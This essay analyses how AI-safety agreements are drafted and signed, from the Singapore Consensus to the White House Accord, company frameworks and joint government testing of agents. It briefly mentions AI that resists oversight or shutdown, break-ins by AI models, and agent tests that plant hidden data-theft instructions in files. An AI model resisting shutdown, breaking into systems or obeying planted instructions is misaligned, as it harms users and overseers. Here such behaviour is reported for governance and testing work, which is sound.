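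However, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found in 2016 that government review and approval generally made them longer. The cuts in Berlin concerned which countries were responsible and how they should cooperate, and sentences on those subjects could affect a government's bargaining position. Governments have less reason to bargain over statements about the physical climate, and in 2021 they approved a sentence calling human influence on warming "unequivocal".

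Approval adds authority, but governments can still distance themselves from what they have approved. In October 2018, they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report, which they could do without disputing any of its findings.

For AI, findings about particular countries' companies, or about who should pay for safety, would carry a comparable danger. A body that wants governments to approve its summary can limit the damage by leaving the full chapters to the scientists.

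### Rivals who agree on research

The Singapore Consensus avoids many disputes by focusing on which technical research would make AI safer. It does not address whether anyone should slow AI development, who should regulate AI, or how much risk is acceptable.

A planning committee of eight academics from North America, China and Singapore wrote a consultation draft for the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research plans from companies, governments and universities. They sent the draft to the more than 100 people from 11 countries attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and revised it several times in response to their comments.

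The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals, so their participation did not commit their employers to anything.

The writers made agreement easier in two ways. They stated how they used terms such as "alignment" and "control" without claiming that their definitions were better than others. They also looked for "areas of mutual interest", such as research on thresholds for unacceptable risk, where a company or country gains by sharing results even with a competitor, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Ben Bucknall and colleagues, whom the writers cite for this idea, warn that some joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities or reveal sensitive information. They think methods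 of verifying what an AI developer has done are among the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a second edition in July, after another meeting in Singapore in May. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributor list included Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei; the first edition's list had no large Chinese AI company. The steering committee grew to 14 members and now included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

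The first edition had three parts, on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The second added a fourth, on society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also identified three urgent subjects: misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and AI that resists testing or oversight. A companion report covers ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

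The companion report is less about what to study and more about what companies should do, and it draws heavily on developers' accounts of their own practices. Those accounts are valuable because outsiders seldom see how companies run agents internally. But they may also lead the writers to treat what companies already do as good practice, while a campaign group might want more expensive measures.

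A list of research topics is unusually easy to agree on, because members can add a subject without removing anyone else's. Bengio and colleagues, for example, identify urgent work on cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control, among other subjects. They give little guidance to a funder who can fund only one of these, and contributors who agree on the list might well disagree about which one to choose.

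Some critics think such agreement avoids the most important question. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contributed to the first edition alongside researchers from companies racing to build more powerful AI. Later that year, his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a book that safety research was far from ready for superintelligence and that only an international halt could prevent extinction. Bourgon and a researcher at OpenAI could agree on every topic on the list and still disagree about whether to train the next model.

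Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make almost the opposite criticism of technical approaches to AI safety. They argue that safety depends mostly on how people use a model, so efforts to make the model itself safe are limited in what they can achieve. Song and colleagues accepted part of this point in 2025, when they called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. The new part on society's defences goes further in answering the criticism.

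The Singapore Consensus also may not be independent confirmation of the International AI Safety Report. Its first edition adopted much of the report's structure. Bengio helped lead both projects, and two of the Singapore document's main writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on the report. The overlap makes the texts more consistent, but if those people share a blind spot, it could appear in both.

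The second edition describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but it also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use them. It describes the science on child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature and lists the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that people can strip out of a model. Of these, only the removable safeguards are mainly a problem for technical researchers.

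## Collecting signatures and what they mean

Pledges and open statements seldom have room for a footnote recording a member's objection, as a scientific report can, so somebody who dislikes a clause must either sign anyway or not sign at all. Organisers adjust the text to attract the signatories they want, and readers then have to work out what each person meant by signing.

### What another clause costs

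Suppose 100 people might sign a statement and 90 of them would accept any given clause. A statement with one clause gets 90 signatures. With ten clauses, the number depends on how much the objections overlap. If the same ten people dislike every clause, 90 people still sign. If the objections are unrelated, only about 35 people accept all ten clauses, and if a different ten people object to each clause, nobody signs. Organisers who know their signers well can therefore risk a longer text than those writing to strangers.

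An extra clause can also attract people. A trade union with no view on superintelligence may sign a text that protects jobs and put up with the rest. The open statements on AI since 2023 include examples of both approaches:

| Statement | What the signers want | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful models | Many researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
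| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk, with no named measure | Many researchers and the heads of all three companies |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A long list, including a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Unions, religious groups, campaign groups and public figures |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools to control the pace of AI development | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies |
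| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Isolation of models capable of cyberattacks, and an international oversight body | About 400 scientists from 34 countries |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the pause letter in 2023. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the statement put more emphasis on existential risk than the pause letter did, but did not call for restrictions. Company leaders were willing to sign the more alarming text, probably because it did not commit them to anything. Two months of public debate may also have made them more willing.

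David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, had the idea for a one-sentence statement and helped the Center develop it. The organisers explained in a short introduction that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. It suited that aim because researchers could no longer dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders held. As guidance for a government, it does badly on the third test of coherence, because apart from the vague word "priority", nothing in it requires, forbids or requests anything.

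### A coalition across political lines

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration grew out of a closed meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Its five themes are human control, concentrated power, human experience, personal liberty and companies' legal responsibility. It calls for mandatory off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Its signers include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

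The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 40 organisations as endorsers. They include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. These groups oppose one another on many subjects, but few of them would lose anything if AI companies faced stricter rules. The declaration's length probably helped it attract endorsers, because a union and a family organisation could each find a clause about its own members.

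The endorsing organisations include no frontier developers, the companies that would have to obey the rules. The declaration is good evidence that left and right can agree on restricting AI, which matters to a politician counting votes. It is much weaker evidence that the measures would work, since the people who know how to build an off-switch, or why one might fail, mostly work outside the endorsing organisations.

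### Personal signatures and seventy comments

"Pacing the Frontier" is about 160 words long and ends with one request. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, identifies three choices that widened its support: the organisers asked for preparation instead of immediate action, used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had used "pause", and did not state the full danger.

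Mowshowitz thinks the organisers put as much content into the text as they could while still getting the signatures they wanted. This is hard to verify, because nobody knows who would have signed a blunter version. Organisers can find out by privately showing two drafts to a few dozen likely signers and comparing their answers.

Nate Soares thought the statement was too soft. He objected to its opening, where the signers say that AI could create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers who argue over whether a bridge is somewhat likely or almost certain to collapse, then start a joint statement by praising the commute it might offer. He approved of the next lines, on AI research accelerating beyond human understanding or control. Mowshowitz found Soares's reaction to some of the wording too harsh, but also wanted a stronger opening.

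The organisers asked people to sign as individuals, which let employees join without waiting for their companies. Stephanie Chan of Google said she was signing in a personal capacity, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added that he did not speak for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI worded its endorsement carefully, saying it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its endorsement therefore does not show that the company has agreed to slow down.

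Counts of individual signatures should also be compared with the number of people who work at each company. A first-day copy of the website, published by akrolsmir, lists 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask, whose slightly later figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided the signatures by each company's staff on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind unit. Many of the other 96% of the three workforces may never have received an invitation, so they had not necessarily refused. Anthropic's staff also had the encouragement of seeing their chief executive sign.

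Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers, 267 people, were anonymous. Anonymity protects people who fear their managers or a hostile public, and this list still showed each anonymous signer's employer. But outsiders have to rely on the organisers to check that each person exists and works where they claim to. In 2023 the pause letter briefly carried false signatures, including those of Xi Jinping and of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who disagreed with its premise.

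Organisers can also influence how a list looks. The website listed chief scientists and company founders first. One OpenAI employee, widely known online as "roon", said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

The most unusual feature was the space for comments, which 70 of the first 1,134 signers used. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who was deeply wary of how governments might use the technology, called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

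These comments work like dissent notes, and organisers can collect them without reopening the text. They are a poor measure of opinion, though, because 94% of signers left none and those who did may hold stronger views than the rest. To find out how signers are divided, organisers could add one multiple-choice question to the form, such as whether the signer would support a slowdown today, and publish the totals.

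Signers also lose control over how other people use their names. A week after publication, Gottheimer (2026), a member of the US Congress, said in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* that he supported the letter because recent break-ins by AI models proved that the country needed "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the signers had not requested. Some signers, like Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, would welcome his support, while others had signed because the request was so modest. By early August the list had 1,324 names, as Willison noted, and a politician can cite all of them in support of any policy that sounds related. The organisers could have reduced this risk by adding a sentence on what the signers had not agreed to.

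### A more demanding letter from scientists

In October 2026, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote to governments about the oversight of advanced AI. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and to put them under independent oversight. They also wanted a new international body to set standards for containing such models and keep a register of serious security incidents. The signers said that voluntary commitments from industry were not enough.

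Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) describes a further principle for models that connect to the internet, which is that developers should give a model only as much freedom as is justified by how well they can foresee whether its actions will cause a security failure. Bengio announced the letter on X, but press reports do not identify who drafted it. Not knowing the drafter matters less here than it would for a pledge, because readers can judge the proposals on their merits.

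The letter had about a third as many signers as "Pacing the Frontier", but the numbers are hard to compare because one group of organisers recruited inside a few companies and the other recruited scientists around the world. The October signers also agreed on much more. If an AI company let a model capable of cyberattacks go online during a test without strong containment, almost all of the October signers would probably object, while the July signers would have no common answer.

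LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports his view that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. He could hold that view and still favour containment standards, which are an engineering remedy. He might object to the international body, the letter's tone or its other signers. A missing signature does not show why someone did not sign. Organisers who want a particular critic's support should ask which clause is the obstacle, since they may be able to change it.

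### Mark Zuckerberg's draft

When executives sign for their companies, the companies have to keep the promises, so it matters more who drafts them. In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies that build frontier models promise to monitor them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee then check the controls.

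Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the pledge to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who had sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that they discussed concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before a lunch with President Trump on 29 September.

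The sources for this account are anonymous, but two news organisations reported it separately. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports that five people described the meeting to Politico and called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and government officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

The single-text method relies on a neutral drafter, and Zuckerberg was not neutral. The text opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Huang had argued for the same principle over a coordinated pause earlier that month, and Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for one, signed the text, which does not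 mention the pace of development.

Amodei's signature still makes sense, because he could support the controls and keep asking for more. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that he told reporters after the lunch that how to address the risks "is still under discussion". His signature is best read as acceptance of the accord's contents, not as agreement that they are sufficient.

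Letting an interested party write the draft sped up the process. Experts took about nine months to write the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and Meta refused to sign it. Zuckerberg's draft became a signed accord in about a week. He was likely to accept his own text, and the other companies had little reason to refuse a page with no penalties or dates.

Six executives signed for industry: Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump signed too, although the four layers of control are duties for companies. He told reporters that a large group of AI leaders had signed, but many at the lunch had not. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir among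 the attendees who did not sign.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which leaves a gap because both develop models and run many other companies' models on their cloud services. Both had signed the EU's far more detailed code, so their absence does not show that they reject such commitments. A signature list would be more informative if its organisers also published which companies they had invited.

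### The dates added in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when representatives of the six signatories met the government's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, report these commitments:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
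|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" for independent board members to meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make the accord firmer than it was in September, because anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by New Year's Eve. They are also fairly easy to meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, each company can set its own minimum standards, and a company that fails to hold its board meeting can say that it aimed to.

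Business Standard points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but until they do, two auditors could examine similar models and reach opposite conclusions without either company violating the accord. The companies may also disagree with their auditors about access. Tamindir mentions an October Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with the information they gathered, weeks after the companies joined a voluntary scheme for such evaluators.

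### Ten principles without a signature

In September 2026, King Charles III invited about 30 senior figures from the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland. A royal official said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. On 4 December he launched ten "Dumfries House Principles" at Buckingham Palace. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them, and reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, facilitated the talks.

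Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) says the BBC reported that the companies had agreed to the principles but that none had formally signed them. Royal sources pointed to the companies' help with drafting and their attendance at the reception as signs of voluntary support. The principles have no enforcement mechanism or reporting requirement.

The document goes further than the White House Accord in several places. One clause reserves decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty for human beings, and requires that people really make them instead of approving them as a formality. Another says that "technical power confers no right to govern". The document also proposes that red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The National quotes a clause under which AI developers and deployers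 "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which could help a lawyer suing a company that signed it.

Leaving out signatures probably made that language possible. Company lawyers have less reason to remove a sentence that no executive will sign. Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed off the White House Accord, were both represented at the palace. But without signatures, nobody can tell which company accepts which principle. Huang, who had attended the September meeting, was absent in December, though Nvidia sent representatives. Anthropic sent its regional policy leader. Attending a royal reception shows goodwill, but a company that later used AI to refuse someone medical care without human review could truthfully say it had never signed the principles.

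Bringing companies together in this way is a reasonable first step if each company has to accept or reject the principles one by one in the next text. Companies would have to state their objections, and readers could see which principles some companies reject.

### What governments signed in Paris and New Delhi

Governments face the same trade between content and signatures, with the complication that a large country's refusal becomes news in itself. A series of AI summits has produced three declarations that show how the wording and the list of signers changed:

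| Summit | Emphasis | Signers | United States and United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety, including severe harm from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI, and coordinated international governance | About 60 countries | Both declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access, security and voluntary measures led by industry | More than 80 countries | Both signed |

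In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments affirmed that people should design and use AI in a way that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The signatories, which included China and the United States, also recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

The Paris statement put more weight on closing digital divides, protecting the environment and avoiding concentrated markets. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The United States therefore seems to have refused to sign because the text pointed toward too much regulation, and Britain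 because it was too thin, so changing the text to suit one might well have made it less acceptable to the other.

A year later, both signed in New Delhi. MeriTalk notes that the declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and for policy frameworks that enable innovation fits the Trump administration's positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector.

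The change of wording probably helped persuade the United States to sign again. The same administration had refused in Paris, so a change of government cannot explain the difference, though relations with the host may have played a part. The wording does less to explain why Britain signed. Britain had objected that the Paris statement did too little to clarify global governance, and this objection seems to apply to the New Delhi statement too, since support for voluntary measures does little to clarify it. Britain's wish to stay aligned with the United States may have mattered both times.

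The growing number of signers is weak evidence of growing agreement. Countries can sign only if they are asked, and Britain invited a small group to Bletchley Park, while France and India held much larger events. A better way to compare the declarations is to choose a case and ask what each would require. For example, if a company refused to show a government its safety tests, none of the three declarations would oblige any country to act.

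### A start or a substitute

Supporters of thin agreements see them as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Ullas Gargi of Meta, in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", offered the ozone treaties as a model. In 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that did not limit any ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed on limits, and every country eventually joined.

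In AI, the Bletchley declaration was not binding, but the same summit led to the International AI Safety Report. The White House Accord gained deadlines nine weeks after the signing. People who have met once find it easier to meet again, and a company that has publicly accepted the idea of an outside auditor can no longer object to audits in principle.

Critics think a weak agreement can satisfy the demand for action and so remove the pressure for a stronger one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development, then praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw in the industry. In October, two weeks after companies had made voluntary commitments, scientists wrote that such commitments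 were not enough.

A critic who claims that the accord replaced a law would need evidence that a law was otherwise likely. Trump opposed restrictions before anyone signed, so a law may have been unlikely in the short term anyway. The risk of replacing a law is greater in Congress, where members undecided about legislation can now point to the companies' promises. The opposite can also happen, as in Gottheimer's statement, where he used a modest request to argue for mandatory rules.

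The ozone case does not settle the matter either, because scientists reported a hole over Antarctica within months of the Vienna signing, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. Governments also started with a weak convention on climate change in 1992, and global emissions kept rising for decades. A weak first text seems to lead to a stronger one when new evidence arrives and the main producers can afford to comply. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 supplied some evidence, but nobody has a cheap substitute for the most capable models.

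Organisers can make a next step more likely by writing it into the first text. In the accord, the signers say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", without naming an event that would justify doing so. They could have agreed to support a law if, for example, an auditor found that a signatory's controls had failed and the company did not repair them within 90 days. The next step for the Dumfries House Principles may come from governments. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The red lines that no company has signed could be put to governments there.

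## Checking that the position holds in practice

Anyone drafting red lines for the G20 summit has nearly a year to find out whether the text's supporters agree on what it requires. In a first check, which takes an afternoon, members separately apply the text to the same few cases and the convener compares their answers. This is a practical way to run the second test of coherence, and it works for any text that somebody will have to apply, from a one-page pledge to a technical standard.

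### The same-case test

1. Someone other than the drafter writes a few short cases. Each should depend on one doubtful word, and at least one should come from a real incident.
2. Each member answers alone, according to what the text requires and not what they wish it required, and marks the word that decided the answer.
3. The convener counts the matching answers and traces each difference to a word or clause.
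4. If members turn out to have meant the same thing, the drafter repairs the wording. If they meant different things, the body settles the point under its decision rule.
5. Members try the repaired text on fresh cases, because a repair may fit only the old ones.

Suppose the body from the earlier example has rewritten its release rule:

> A developer must not release a new model until an outside evaluator has tested it, and must not release it if it raises novices' success rate on the laboratory task by more than 10%.

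Five members then consider three cases:

- **Case 1.** An evaluator finds that novices succeed 20% of the time without the model and 28% with it. May the company release it?
- **Case 2.** Another tested model raises the success rate from 20% to 35%. May the company sell access to 200 chosen business customers, but not to the public?
- **Case 3.** A model already on sale raised the rate only from 20% to 21%. May the company now let it search scientific databases, without a new test?

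| Member | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Campaign group | No | No | No |
| Regulator | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist | Yes | No | No |
| Standards expert | Yes | No | Yes |
| Matching pairs, out of 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Five members make ten pairs. In case 1, four pairs match: three among the members who answered "yes" and one between the two who answered "no". Over the three cases, 14 of 30 pairs match, or 47%. This is close to the lowest possible score of 40%, because five people answering "yes" or "no" always produce at least four matching pairs.

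In case 1, the members had read "10%" differently. A rise from 20% to 28% is an increase of eight percentage points, but also of 40%. All five members wanted a limit in percentage points, so the drafter writes that. In case 2, the company had thought of a sale to chosen customers as a trial. It concedes that a customer could misuse the model, and the drafter defines "release" as giving access to anyone outside the company.

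Case 3 is harder. The members disagree about whether a model with a new tool is a "new model" because they want different things. The company thinks testing every added tool would cost too much, and the scientist thinks a search tool could change what a novice can do. After the first two repairs the score is 24 out of 30, and better wording can't raise it. The members have to vote or compromise, perhaps by requiring a new test only for listed kinds of tool.

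A high score shows only that members apply the rule alike. All five could apply a poor laboratory task in the same way. Matching answers can also rest on different reasons, so members should mark the deciding word even when they agree.

### One promise and three thresholds

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate. This probably helped companies from the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates sign the same commitments, but it also meant that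 they had not agreed on how much risk was too much.

The frameworks that three of them published in 2025 show the result. Each defines a level of help with biological weapons at which stronger safeguards become necessary:

| Company and version | Who receives help | With what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and using them | "Significantly" helps |
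| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks in a set of reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm on a "severe" scale |

A new model might help a biology graduate grow a known virus far better than anything available in 2021, but no better than models already on sale. It would cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI compares models with what was available in 2021. It may not cross Google DeepMind's, since a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get might add little expected harm. Under Anthropic's definition, the answer depends on what the evaluator compares the model with. The companies could therefore agree on every measurement and still classify the model differently.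 They could also disagree about a model that helps a rich group without any scientists, because Google DeepMind's definition refers to resources and the other two refer to training.

The companies have acted more alike than their definitions suggest. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither had shown that its model crossed the threshold, but both acted because they could not rule it out. Shared caution can make up for differences in wording, at least while the precautions are not too burdensome.

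Companies can also revise what they have committed to do when a model crosses a threshold. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the lead to less careful ones. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which companies did not make their promise conditional on competitors' actions.

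More than 1,000 people have since signed a statement accusing Anthropic of weakening its commitments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The Center led the statement, so the accusation is not an independent finding. There is also some evidence of restraint. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed an early stage of training its next model by six weeks.

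Another dispute was about when a model counts as released. Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later, explaining that it considered the release "experimental". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute is a real example of case 2, and a same-case test in Seoul might have exposed the ambiguity before anyone signed, though some companies might then have asked for an exemption for trials.

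### Scoring what companies did

The easiest promise to check is the promise to publish a safety framework. Twenty companies signed up to do so by the Paris summit of February 2025. By that November, at least 12 companies had a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or said clearly which capabilities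 would make them pause development.

The researchers measured the frameworks against good practice elsewhere, which is a much higher standard than the Seoul text sets, so these low scores do not mean that companies broke two-thirds of their promises. The researchers also graded only documents, so a company with an excellent framework that its managers ignored would have scored well.

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared company frameworks with existing international risk management standards. They found that the standards are often abstract, were not written for the most capable AI, and change too slowly to keep up with it. They therefore recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the companies' more specific work on frontier risks.

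In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the companies on a detailed rubric based on the commitments and gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

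That last result needs careful reading, because a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, and companies have good reason to keep security details from thieves. Wang and colleagues treat the silence as part of the problem, since the public can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing is protecting its weights. One remedy is to let an auditor inspect the security and publish only whether it meets a named standard. Scores for companies that joined late, or that mostly build products on other firms' models, are also harder to compare with those of the first signatories.

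Neither study could test the most important Seoul promise, which is to stop if the risk becomes intolerable. To test it, someone would have to see a company's internal evidence when the company decides whether to stop.

### Governments test the same models together

Government institutes have run something close to a same-case test on AI models. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After talks in San Diego in late 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. Its members now concentrate on how to measure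 AI.

In the first exercise, a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in ten languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers.

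In their third joint exercise, the institutes moved on to testing agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran a separate part of the exercise on cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is a member of the network but is not on the list of participants.

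Grading was difficult because the right behaviour depends on what the user wants. If a user asks an agent to find a fake passport, refusing is a pass. If the request is innocent but a file contains a hidden instruction to steal data, refusing the whole task is a fail, because the agent should do the work and ignore the instruction. Graders who disagree about the user's intention will therefore give the same refusal opposite marks. The researchers compared two AI judges with human graders, and one of the judges officially supported only English.

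The researchers counted a disagreement only when the human and the AI judge differed on pass or fail. If one thought an agent had completed a fraud and the other thought it had done only part of one, both marked a fail, so this counted as agreement. That is sensible for a headline figure, but a body whose rule treats attempted and completed harm differently would need the more detailed comparison, which the researchers also made for some cases.

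In the cybersecurity part, the researchers separately analysed variations in the wording of the agents' instructions and bugs in the virtual machines the agents worked on. Either can change a score even when the model has not changed.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. The two teams agreed on 12 everyday office and customer service tasks and on the grading criteria, then built their test environments separately to see whether the environment affected the findings. Both used a second AI model to play the user. In the Korean version, the agent had to decide to consult the simulated user, as it would any other tool, while in the Singaporean version the agent and the simulated user took turns. An agent that rarely asks questions might therefore do worse in the Korean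 setup, even though the task is the same.

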